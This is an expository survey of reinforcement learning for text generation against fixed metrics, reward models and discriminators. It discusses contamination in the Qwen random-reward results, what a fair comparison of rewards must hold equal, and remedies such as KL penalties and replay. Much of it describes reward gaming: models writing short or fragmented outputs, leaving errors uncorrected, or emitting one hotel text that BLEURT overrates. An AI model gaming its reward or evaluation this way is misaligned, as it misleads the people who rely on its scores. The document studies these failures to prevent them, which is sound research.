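Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a simpler explanation for part of the Qwen result. Qwen's earlier training data evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems, so further training could raise its score by helping it recall them. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, the rate was 0% for both models.

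A further test used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

The starting score was also misleadingly low, because each question was wrapped in Qwen's official chat format, which the base model had not learned to use and which sharply reduced its accuracy. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the format, so training mostly restored the accuracy it already had without the format. Google's translation team had a milder version of this problem when better beam-search settings halved the measured benefit of the GLEU reward.

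#### A few lucky runs

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more task-focused text. Both learned from exactly the same sampled answers and the same coin tosses, in 16 runs each:

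| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting accuracy | Best run | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the result depends on what the model has already learned as well as on the reward. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points and the other fifteen averaged only about 0.4, so nearly all of the mean gain comes from one run. A team that ran this experiment once or twice would probably have concluded that random rewards have no effect, which may be why Wu, Zhang and colleagues found no reliable gain on their arithmetic problems.

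Training can improve accuracy even when the questions are meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one run. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

These experiments support the older warning that a higher score after reward training doesn't prove that the generator learned anything from the reward. They don't support sharpening as the general cause, and correct rewards still gave larger or steadier gains in the Qwen experiments. All of these experiments measured accuracy on problems with one right answer, so the size of the effect may be quite different in translation or error correction.

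### What a fair comparison of rewards must hold equal

In the translation system of Yang and colleagues, the number of sampled completions mattered more than the choice of reward. The table gives BLEU scores on three Chinese–English test sets for their recurrent network, which they trained on a mixture of the discriminator and BLEU:

| Completions per token | 2003 test | 2004 test | 2005 test | Average gain |
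|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 33.93 | 35.67 | 32.24 | – |
| 5 or 10 | no gain or unstable | no gain or unstable | no gain or unstable | – |
| 15 | 34.91 | 36.09 | 33.45 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 35.97 | 37.32 | 34.03 | 1.83 |
| 25 | 36.04 | 37.52 | 33.91 | 1.88 |
| 30 | 36.01 | 37.54 | 33.76 | 1.82 |

Increasing the number of completions from 15 to 20 added 0.96 points, while replacing BLEU with the discriminator added only 0.53 on the same tests. If one reward had used 15 completions and the other 20, that difference could have determined which reward looked better.

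The size of this jump is odd, however. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of completions, so it falls by 13% from 15 to 20 completions and by 18% from 20 to 30. Yet the gain apparently doubled with the first, smaller reduction and didn't grow with the second. Yang and colleagues reported one score per setting, so part of the jump may be luck. They also varied the number of completions only for the mixed reward, so their results don't show whether a discriminator needs more completions than BLEU does.

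Yang and colleagues' BLEU reward, unlike their discriminator's, had no baseline, so training on it could sharpen the model's output distribution regardless of translation quality. On familiar text, Kiegeland and Kreutzer gained 0.16 points with beam search and 0.36 with greedy decoding by subtracting a baseline. In Yang and colleagues' four comparisons, the discriminator beat BLEU by 0.16 to 0.53 points. The missing baseline could account for much of that lead, though the two papers' systems differ too much for an exact correction.

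The table below lists six things to hold equal and gives an example of how much each can change BLEU when the reward stays the same. "Familiar" and "new" refer to Kiegeland and Kreutzer's two generators.

| Hold equal | Example | Effect on BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 20 completions instead of 15 (Yang and colleagues) | +0.96 |
| Baseline | Subtracting a running average (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | +0.16 familiar, +1.91 new |
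| Reward scale | Rescaling to between −0.5 and 0.5 (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | +0.06 familiar, +0.88 new |
| Likelihood mixing | A likelihood weight of 0.3 instead of 0 (Wu, Tian and colleagues) | +0.16 to +0.32 |
| Tuning effort | Trying a sampling temperature of 0.8 (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | +0.02 familiar, +1.20 new |
| Random seeds | Standard deviation over three runs (Kiegeland and Kreutzer) | 0.04 familiar, 0.56 new |

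Some procedural choices matter very little. Wu, Tian and colleagues tried reward shaping, which rewards each token for how much it raised the BLEU of the sentence so far, instead of giving every token the final score. This changed BLEU by at most 0.05 points.

Each reward should get its own tuning search, with the same number of trials. GRPO standardises every reward in the same way, which makes the baseline and scale easier to match.

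The number of runs needed depends on how much the results vary. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.56 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.79, so a lead of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the same lead would be convincing after a few runs.

The error-correction study by Raheja and Alikaniotis met these conditions better than Yang and colleagues did on samples and baselines, because it used one sample and a running average for every reward. It fell short on tuning and repeated runs. Wu, Xia and colleagues changed the training procedure along with the reward. Their discriminator scored one sample per sentence, while minimum risk training on BLEU scored several candidates at once. Scoring several candidates should have helped BLEU, so this difference is unlikely to explain the discriminator's lead.

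A fair study also needs one generator trained on an uninformative reward and another that continues likelihood training for the same number of updates. Raheja and Alikaniotis accidentally came close to the first with their single-sentence discriminator, which barely distinguished between uncorrected sentences. It made generators worse on FCE and CoNLL-14, while the sentence-pair discriminator, used with the same procedure, improved them on both. The procedure alone therefore probably did not produce the gain on those two test sets.

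## How can a generator raise a fixed metric without writing better text?

A fixed metric keeps its flaws throughout training, so the policy gradient reinforces high-scoring text whether the score comes from good writing or a flaw in the formula. Researchers call it reward gaming when the reward rises but the text doesn't improve.

Both versions of GLEU score some faulty outputs surprisingly well. In this table, the learner wrote "he go to school yesterday" and the reference is "he went to school yesterday". The GLEU (correction) scores use the smoothing that replaces zero and negative counts with 1.

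| Output | Fault | GLEU (translation) | GLEU (correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| he go to school yesterday | Error left in place | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| he goes to school yesterday | Wrong tense | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| school yesterday went to he | Scrambled | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| he to school yesterday | Verb deleted | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| he went to school today | Wrong day | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| he went to school | Day left out | 0.71 | 0.78 |

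GLEU (translation) gives the first four outputs the same score because each matches 7 of the reference's 14 n-grams. GLEU (correction) ranks the uncorrected sentence last, as its source penalty is meant to do. But it scores the scrambled sentence and the one without a verb higher than "he goes to school yesterday", whose only error is its tense.

GLEU's penalty applies only to n-grams that the output keeps from the source, so a generator can avoid it by deleting the faulty word. Smoothing increases the gain from deletion in short sentences but doesn't cause it. In a 20-word sentence with one wrong word in the middle, the unsmoothed score is 0.71 if the generator keeps the word and 0.86 if it deletes the word or replaces it with another wrong one.

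These scores show which outputs the formulas reward, but a generator won't necessarily learn to produce those outputs. After likelihood training, a generator rarely samples scrambled sentences, so the reward seldom reinforces them. Short or unchanged outputs are a more immediate risk because the generator already produces them often.

### Leaving words out or guessing them

*Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2012) examines why some Arabic–English systems produced overly short translations. These were older statistical systems, where tuning adjusts the weights of components such as a phrase table and a language model. The tuning method compared pairs of candidate translations using BLEU+1, a sentence score that adds 1 to both the number of matching n-grams and the total number of n-grams before dividing the first by the second.

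Adding a match amounts to pretending that the reference has one more word and that the output contains it. The brevity penalty still uses the reference's real length, so it is too weak relative to the inflated precision. In the example above, BLEU+1 gives "he went to school" 0.78 and "he went to school today" 0.76, so leaving out an uncertain word scores slightly higher than guessing wrong.

Nakov and colleagues measured the length of the translations relative to the references. NIST and IWSLT are test collections with four references and one reference per sentence. The third column swaps the IWSLT tuning and test sets. All ratios are for the tuning data:

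| Tuning objective | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 for each sentence | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| BLEU+1 with an adjusted brevity penalty | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| BLEU+1 with a bonus for long outputs | 0.992 | 1.024 | 1.033 |
| BLEU for the whole corpus | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The sentence score favored short translations. On the NIST tuning data, tuning for sentences gave a higher average sentence score than tuning for the corpus (46.20 against 45.83) but a lower corpus BLEU (45.65 against 45.83). A different tuning algorithm, MIRA, normally produced translations of about the right length, but its length ratios fell to between 0.974 and 0.986 with BLEU+1 as its objective, so the objective caused most of the shortening.

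The adjusted brevity penalty adds 1 to the reference length as well. In the example, this lowers the scores to 0.61 for the short output and 0.62 for the wrong guess, which reverses their order. The adjusted penalty raised BLEU on the test data by 0.04 to 0.65 points. The bonus for long outputs helped on NIST but made the IWSLT translations too long and lowered their scores by up to 0.71 points. Nakov and colleagues therefore recommended trying several corrections and choosing the one whose length ratio on the tuning data is closest to 1. They had no human ratings, so it is unclear how much readers would have missed in the shorter translations.

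Google's GLEU removes the advantage of short outputs by taking the minimum of precision and recall. As the table shows, "he went to school" scores 0.71 with or without a wrong final word. Until the output is as long as the reference, adding a wrong word doesn't lower the score, and adding a right one raises it. To maximize its score, a generator that isn't sure which day the source mentions should therefore always guess, though many readers would prefer no day to a wrong one. GLEU (correction) uses BLEU's brevity penalty instead of recall. With it, guessing the last word improves the expected score only if the guess is right at least a third of the time.

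Overlap metrics also give most of their reward for words that are easy to match. Suppose a 20-word reference ends with the day of a meeting, which may be its most important word. A translation that gets only the day wrong still matches 70 of the 74 n-grams and scores 0.95 on GLEU (translation).

Learned metrics can have a similar weakness. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 case study by Amrhein and Sennrich in which COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, was insensitive to numbers and names. The mistranslated names in TranslateGemma's Japanese–English output may have a related cause, since learned metrics supplied part of its reward.

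One remedy is to give important words more weight. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) did this with ROUGE, a set of overlap metrics used for summaries. It also added a second reward for entailment, meaning that the summary's statements follow logically from another text. The combination scored higher on automatic metrics than ROUGE alone. Human judges also found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system, but that system was trained without rewards, so the human comparison doesn't show how much the extra rewards improved on plain ROUGE.

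### Summaries made of fragments

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Five crowd workers rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, was not part of the reward:

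| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE-L reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest scores on both metrics and by far the least readable summaries. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, began with two sentences copied almost exactly from the article and ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article.

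The formula helps explain why fragments can pay. If the shared series has $L$ words, the output has $c$ and the reference has $r$, the version of ROUGE-L that weights precision and recall equally is

$$F = \frac{2L}{c + r}$$

Adding a word raises the expected score if its chance of extending the shared series is greater than half the current score, or $L/(c+r)$. At a score of 0.39, a 20% chance is enough. Common words such as "in" and "and" may well reach that, even when they don't form a sentence. Story generators trained on the translation metric METEOR have strung common phrases together in a similar way. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts two-word runs, but the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

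GLEU (translation) is better protected against this kind of padding. Once the output is as long as the reference, each extra word adds four n-grams to the denominator, but an isolated common word can add only one match, so adding it raises the score only if the score is below 0.25. But the minimum doesn't protect against bad word order, as the scrambled sentence in the first table shows.

Mixing in likelihood training fixed the readability problem. The mixed model's summaries were the most readable of the three, and the model kept somewhat less than half of the gain in ROUGE-L. However, likelihood training makes text fluent without ensuring that it is true. The mixed model's summary of the Button article includes the false statement "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". Paulus and colleagues also prevented all their models from repeating any three-word sequence, but this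 rule can't stop a model from writing fragments.

### Leaving valid corrections unmade

Correction systems can raise their scores by leaving errors alone when people would fix them in many different ways. *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification* (Choshen and Abend, 2018) gives an example from the 2014 competition. A learner wrote "This is especially to people who are overseas". One human corrector changed "especially to" to "especially true for", and the other changed it to "especially relevant to". None of the systems added a word like "true" or "relevant". Three changed "to" to "for", two made other small edits, and the rest left the sentence as it was.

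To find out how many valid corrections a sentence has, Choshen and Abend collected corrections from crowd workers for 52 sentences of at most 15 words. They then used a statistical method to estimate how many more corrections people would produce. The average was about 1,351 per sentence:

| Share of people who would write the correction | Average number of such corrections | Their combined probability |
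|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 1.35 | 37% |
| At least 1% | 8.72 | 58% |
| At least 0.1% | 74.34 | 75% |
| Any | 1,351.24 | 100% |

Even the rarest corrections in the sample were judged valid 78% of the time. The estimate of 1,351 probably includes some bad corrections, but most of the rare corrections people make are not mistakes.

A few references can't cover all the valid corrections of a sentence. Choshen and Abend simulated a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction and chooses among the valid ones as people do. With two references, its F0.5 was only 0.42. Two real systems scored higher, and they also matched or exceeded human performance on GLEU. All the systems changed far fewer words than people did. The human corrector changed six words in 36 of the test sentences, while no system did so in more than five sentences.

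A generator can get a higher expected reward by leaving a phrase unchanged, even when the phrase is probably wrong. Suppose it is 80% sure that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of finding a valid correction, but the references contain only 30% of valid corrections. If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, correcting the phrase has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Leaving it unchanged has an expected reward of 0.20, the chance that it was already right. F0.5 further increases the incentive to leave phrases unchanged.

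GLEU's source penalty prevents much of this exploit. As before, replacing a word raises the expected score once $q$, the probability that the reference changes it, passes a threshold. Suppose that when the reference does change the word, the replacement matches its choice with probability $c$ instead of half the time. The threshold is then $1/(1+c)$ under plain n-gram precision and $1/(2+c)$ under GLEU (correction). When $c$ is 10%, the thresholds are 91% and 48%.

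The penalty leaves two problems. When $q$ is over 50%, replacing the word raises the expected score even if the new word has no chance of being right. Human correctors also often disagree about which words need changing, so $q$ is below the threshold for many words that a good editor would improve. This may be why cautious systems did well on GLEU despite its penalty. GLEU (translation) has no source penalty, so it doesn't reduce the advantage of leaving errors alone.

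Adding references reduces the bias towards corrections that change few words. Choshen and Abend took 100 candidate corrections per sentence from one system and selected the one with the best F-score. As they increased the number of references from one to ten, the selected corrections changed more words. They tested selection, not training, but a reward based on the same score would favour the same candidates.

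But the benefit of adding references shrinks quickly. Even with 20 references, the perfect corrector matched one of them only about half the time, and each further reference would have added only about 0.4 percentage points. References that also improve fluency make the problem worse, because a sentence has even more valid rewrites than minimal corrections. Raheja and Alikaniotis cited this study when explaining why they kept GLEU out of their discriminator's reward.

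### ROUGE or a model of human preferences?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with a learned metric, a reward model trained to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would choose as better. They hired people to make the 64,832 comparisons used to train it.

One study used ROUGE and a reward model separately to pick the best of several summaries written by the same model, and increased the number of candidates to see how far selecting by each metric could improve the result. People then compared the selected summaries with human-written ones. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and its best result was well below the reward model's, even though ROUGE used the human-written summary to make its choice and the reward model did not.

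ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries got better. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from likelihood-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from models trained with the reward model. On those summaries, the reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time.

A learned metric can be exploited too. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, with a different limit on how far each summariser could move from its starting point. People liked the summaries more after a little training but less after further training, even as the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's choices.

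The reward model also favoured long summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model tested this way preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. The trained summarisers wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered people's preference for them by about 5 percentage points. After this correction, people still preferred the larger summariser's output to the human-written summaries about 65% of the time, so most of its advantage did not come from length.

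To limit exploitation, Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty. For input $x$ and summary $y$, the full reward was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{q_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $q$ is the generator's current probability and $q_0$ its probability before reward training. The penalty keeps the summaries similar to those that the reward model learned from. But the right value of $\beta$ depends on where people's preferences start to fall, and finding that point takes new human judgements. Another remedy is to collect comparisons of the latest summaries and retrain the reward model, so that it is no longer fixed. Stiennon and colleagues did some of this during the project, and their training data took thousands of hours of human work.

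### One translation for every sentence

Yan and colleagues found a more extreme exploit of a learned metric. They trained translation models on several metrics, including BLEURT, using minimum risk training. For English–German translation, training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

The trained model had learned to write about a hotel. It translated 689 of the 3,003 test sentences with the same German text, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff, and another 386 with a nearly identical version. Together these made up 36% of its translations. BLEURT gave this text high scores even when the reference had nothing to do with hotels:

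| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel text |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0.87 |
| a | 0.90 |
| May the sunshine always be with you. | 0.83 |

Yan and colleagues called such outputs universal translations. They found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which would make this kind of text easy for the model to produce. They suspected that BLEURT overrated it because BLEURT's training data came partly from the same sources. BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns it, led to a different universal translation. A German–English model trained on BARTScore often wrote "Mallorca!" over and over.

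The collapse depended on the language as well as the metric. When the models translated into English, training on BLEURT didn't make the other metrics collapse, and several improved. A metric that works well as a reward for one translation direction may fail for another. Shu and colleagues had seen BLEURT rise steadily during training, but that alone can't rule out this kind of failure.

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on English–German translation. The first mixed likelihood training with the BLEURT objective. When the BLEURT objective had a weight of 0.4 to 0.6, the other metrics no longer collapsed, and the learned ones improved. The second remedy combined BLEURT with another metric. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and a related metric, UniTE, by about 14.5%, and the repeated hotel text disappeared. The entropy of the translations rose from 6.58 to 11.55 bits,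 the maximum for 3,003 sentences, which means that practically all the translations were different.

Different translations aren't necessarily good, and the study had no human ratings. Combining metrics helps only if they don't share a flaw. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together, which makes shared flaws more likely. They noted that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

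They didn't test a KL penalty, but the formula suggests when it would help. Suppose the model initially gave the hotel text a probability of $10^{-30}$ as the output for some unrelated English sentence, and training raised it almost to 1. The logarithm of the ratio would be about 69, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 6.9, far more than any possible gain in BLEURT. But if the probability of leaving a learner's sentence unchanged rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the penalty is only 0.11. A KL penalty should therefore work well against strange outputs but poorly against exploits that were common before reward training. Mixing in likelihood training has a similar limit if the references often leave sentences unchanged, as they do in Lang-8.

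### Training on one metric and judging by another

The usual safeguard against reward gaming is to evaluate a generator with a metric that was not part of its reward. This works when the metrics have different weaknesses, as when BLEU immediately exposed the hotel text. But an evaluation metric may share the reward's flaws, or it may penalise changes that readers would welcome. When Yan and colleagues trained an English–German model on COMET, UniTE rose by about 10% and BLEU fell by 15%. They suggested that the model had learned to keep the meaning while using different words from the reference. That is plausible, but neither metric can show whether it is true, because UniTE is too similar to COMET and BLEU penalises good paraphrases.

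*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, 2025) studies this problem as metric interference, which means using the same or related metrics to develop a translation system and to evaluate it. It covers two common practices, filtering training data with a metric and using a metric to choose among a model's outputs. Neither involves a policy gradient, but both favour texts that the metric overrates, as reward training does. Interference strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even on metrics that were not used directly in development. A high XCOMET score is therefore weak evidence that a system trained on the related COMETKiwi translates well.

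Pombal proposed a correction called MintAdjust. On the test set of WMT24, an annual translation competition, it ranked translations and systems more accurately than the best existing metrics for most language pairs, but not all. It therefore reduces the problem but does not remove the need for human judges.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) shows how researchers now try to avoid interference. It used one version of COMETKiwi to choose among candidate translations, then evaluated the chosen translations with five other metrics instead, all of which compare the output with a reference. One of the five was XCOMET, so the check was not fully independent. The study also included a human evaluation, but only for English–Japanese, one of its seven language pairs.

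In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) used automatic metrics to rank the entries in that year's translation competition. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs. They published the preliminary ranking only to help participants write their system descriptions, and said that human evaluation would decide the official one.

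## How can a generator fool a discriminator without writing better text?

A discriminator can use any difference between human text and the generator's text to tell them apart. If human sentences end with a full stop more often, the generator can raise its reward by adding full stops, even if its grammar and meaning don't improve.

### Surface cues

Suppose 90% of human corrections end with a full stop, but only 60% of the generator's do. The best discriminator that looks at nothing else gives these rewards:

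| Output | Human | Generator | $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a full stop | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Has no full stop | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

A discriminator that checks only for a full stop gives a reward of 0.69 to any sentence that has one, so a generator can earn that reward just by adding a full stop. This discriminator still assigns 65% of texts to the right author. In error correction, the best starting accuracies for discriminators were only slightly higher, between 70% and 75%, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a discriminator has learned anything about quality.

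Once the generator ends 90% of its sentences with a full stop, as the real text does, a retrained discriminator can no longer use full stops to tell the two apart. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding every full stop.

Formatting and style can give a discriminator many cues. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) trained small language models on the answers of larger ones, then asked another model to pick out the larger model's answer from each pair. The remaining differences were concentrated in prompts that tested style and format, technical knowledge, or the handling of typos and rewording. Hasan used likelihood training, so the experiment shows which cues are available to a discriminator, but not which ones a generator trained against it would exploit.

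### One error or several

A classifier only has to decide whether a text was written by a human or a machine. Once it can tell from one error that a sentence is machine-written, counting the others hardly improves its training objective. This may be why the single-sentence discriminator of Raheja and Alikaniotis gave nearly the same reward to learner sentences with very different numbers of errors.

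For example, a discriminator might give a sentence with one error a $D$ of 0.02 and a sentence with four errors 0.001. The ranking is right, but the rewards are 0.020 and 0.001, so removing three errors raises the reward by less than 0.02. A surface change that moves $D$ from 0.3 to 0.7 would raise it by 0.85.

The test sentences may also have differed from the discriminator's training data. Raheja and Alikaniotis took their negative examples from the generator, which had already corrected some of the errors, but they tested the discriminator on learners' original sentences. A classifier has no labelled examples to guide its scores on unfamiliar kinds of text.

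### Fluent sentences with the wrong meaning

A single-sentence discriminator is not given the source sentence. Raheja and Alikaniotis pointed out that a generator could therefore get a high reward by producing the same grammatical sentence for every input. For instance, it could output "Thank you for your help" whatever the learner wrote.

Showing the discriminator both the source and the output makes this exploit harder, and in the reported experiments it raised F0.5 on every test set. But a sentence-pair discriminator may not use the source. If missing full stops are enough to identify most of the generator's outputs, the discriminator can reach good accuracy from the output alone.

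Researchers can test whether the discriminator ignores the source by pairing human corrections with the wrong sources and checking whether $D$ stays high. Adding these mismatched pairs to the negative examples should also help, because the same human sentence would then appear with both labels, and the discriminator would need the source to predict the right one. Raheja and Alikaniotis took all their negative examples from the generator, so their results don't show how much this would help.

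In a related check, Hasan trained separate classifiers on the prompt alone, the response alone, and both together. The prompt-only classifier should do no better than chance, because both models answered the same prompts. If it did better, the test data would be revealing the correct labels through the prompts.

### Why generators collapse

The discriminator scores one output at a time, so it doesn't penalize the generator for repeating the same text across outputs. If "Thank you for your help" has a $D$ of 0.9, it gets a reward of 2.30 for every input. The policy gradient makes that sentence more probable, so the generator samples others less often. The generator can't be rewarded for a better sentence it no longer samples, so the collapse reinforces itself.

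Recovering from mode collapse is harder when the generator gets a reward only at the end of a sentence. Raheja and Alikaniotis scored just one sample per input and found that their generator had great difficulty escaping mode collapse.

Retraining the discriminator penalises repetition indirectly, because a sentence's reward falls once the generator writes it far more often than people do. The generator then learns to write that sentence less.

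Once the discriminator learns to penalise a sentence that exploits it, the generator may switch to another. The old sentence then disappears from the negative examples, and later updates to the discriminator can raise that sentence's score again. This can lead to cycling, where the generator returns to an exploit that an earlier discriminator had learned to penalise.

Consider again the learner's sentence that people correct as A 40% of the time, B 30% and C 30%. Suppose the generator has passed through three versions that almost always wrote C, then B, and now A, each with a probability of 98% for its favourite and 1% for each of the others. The best discriminator's rewards depend on which versions supply the negative examples:

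| Source of negative examples | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0.34 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Current version and the one that wrote C | 0.59 | 3.43 | 0.47 |
| All three versions equally | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When the discriminator trains only on the current version's outputs, the rewards strongly favor a jump to B or C. Replaying outputs from all three versions reduces the largest difference in reward from 3.09 to 0.15, so small updates are less likely to send the generator from one extreme to another.

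### Generative adversarial distillation

Generative adversarial distillation is Chi and colleagues' name for their method of imitating GPT-5-Chat. Distillation trains a smaller model, here the generator, on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher.

They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The generators were five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The discriminator received the prompt together with an answer and gave it a score $s$, which, unlike $D$, isn't a probability and has no upper or lower limit. Its training loss for a teacher's answer $y_T$ and a generator's answer $y_G$ was

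$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_T) - s(y_G)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the generator's scores 1, the discriminator gives a probability of 0.73 that the first is the teacher's. Minimising the loss widens the gap between the two scores. Comparing the answers this way worked better than using a standard two-way classifier on each answer separately, with final ratings of 48.9 and 47.9 on LMSYS prompts for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

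Both networks first had one warm-up pass through the data, with the generator learning from the teacher's answers by likelihood training. In each of two further passes, the generator wrote eight answers per prompt, GRPO used the discriminator's scores to update the generator, and the discriminator trained on the new answers. Ordinary distillation used likelihood training for all three passes. Chi and colleagues tried the same two learning rates for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer, but the adversarial passes required much more computation.

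GPT-4o rated each answer alongside a reference answer it had written itself. A score of 50 means that the two got equal ratings. "Other prompts" gives the average for three test sets that were not part of the training data, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna:

| Generator | LMSYS: before | Ordinary | Adversarial | Other prompts: before | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
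| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

Adversarial training beat ordinary distillation for every generator, by 0.5 to 1.6 points on LMSYS and 1.1 to 1.9 on the other prompts. Human annotators compared three of the adversarially trained generators with the original models and with versions trained by ordinary distillation. In almost all these comparisons, they preferred the adversarial version more than half the time and rated it worse less than 30% of the time.

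Adversarial training beat ordinary distillation in seven of eight comparisons when Qwen2.5-14B was the teacher and the two Llama models were the generators. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on using GPT-5-Chat as the teacher.

#### What the frozen discriminator rewarded

The longest answers the generator wrote for the frozen discriminator were 1,300 tokens, close to the training limit of 1,536. The teacher's answers to the LMSYS test prompts averaged 329 tokens.

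A small length difference in the training data could have caused this. After ordinary distillation, the generators' answers averaged 318 to 329 tokens, mostly a little shorter than the teacher's. Suppose the discriminator had learned the score $s = (\text{length} - 325)/50$. It would prefer a 329-token answer to a 320-token one with a probability of only 54%. But a 1,300-token answer would score 19.5, so GRPO would keep reinforcing longer answers.

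A discriminator that is updated during training receives the 1,300-token answers as negative examples and can learn that the teacher doesn't write them. Training with such a discriminator remained stable for thousands of steps.

The answers still became longer. On LMSYS, the adversarially trained generators averaged 372 to 439 tokens, 13% to 33% more than the teacher. On Dolly, they averaged 201 to 263 tokens, compared with the teacher's 149. Ordinary distillation stayed within 8% of the teacher's length on both. Updating the discriminator prevented runaway answers but evidently didn't make the generators match the teacher's length, even though length is one of the easiest cues to measure.

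Chi and colleagues suggested that the generators kept the tendencies in answer length they had before distillation. This explanation fits the SelfInst and Vicuna results better than the LMSYS ones, where answers were 11% to 36% longer than the original models' answers. GPT-4o and the human annotators may have preferred some answers partly for their length, so the gains in the table could overstate the improvement in content.

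### Replaying old outputs

In a follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tested whether replay makes this training more stable. They kept a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons between the teacher's and the generator's answers, and took half of each discriminator batch from this pool and half from the current generator. The generator still learned only from its new answers.

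A generator might stop inventing facts and start refusing to answer. If the discriminator then trains only on refusals, it gets little information about invented facts, although the generator could produce them again. A pool of earlier outputs keeps some of those failures in the training data.

Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model with and without replay, using three random seeds for each model and the same number of discriminator examples and updates either way. Three language models judged the answers on four test sets. Replay improved the results in all 24 combinations of generator, judge and test set. The average gain for each pair of generator and judge was between 1.0 and 2.0 points. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that these comparisons are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests because they share prompts and answers.

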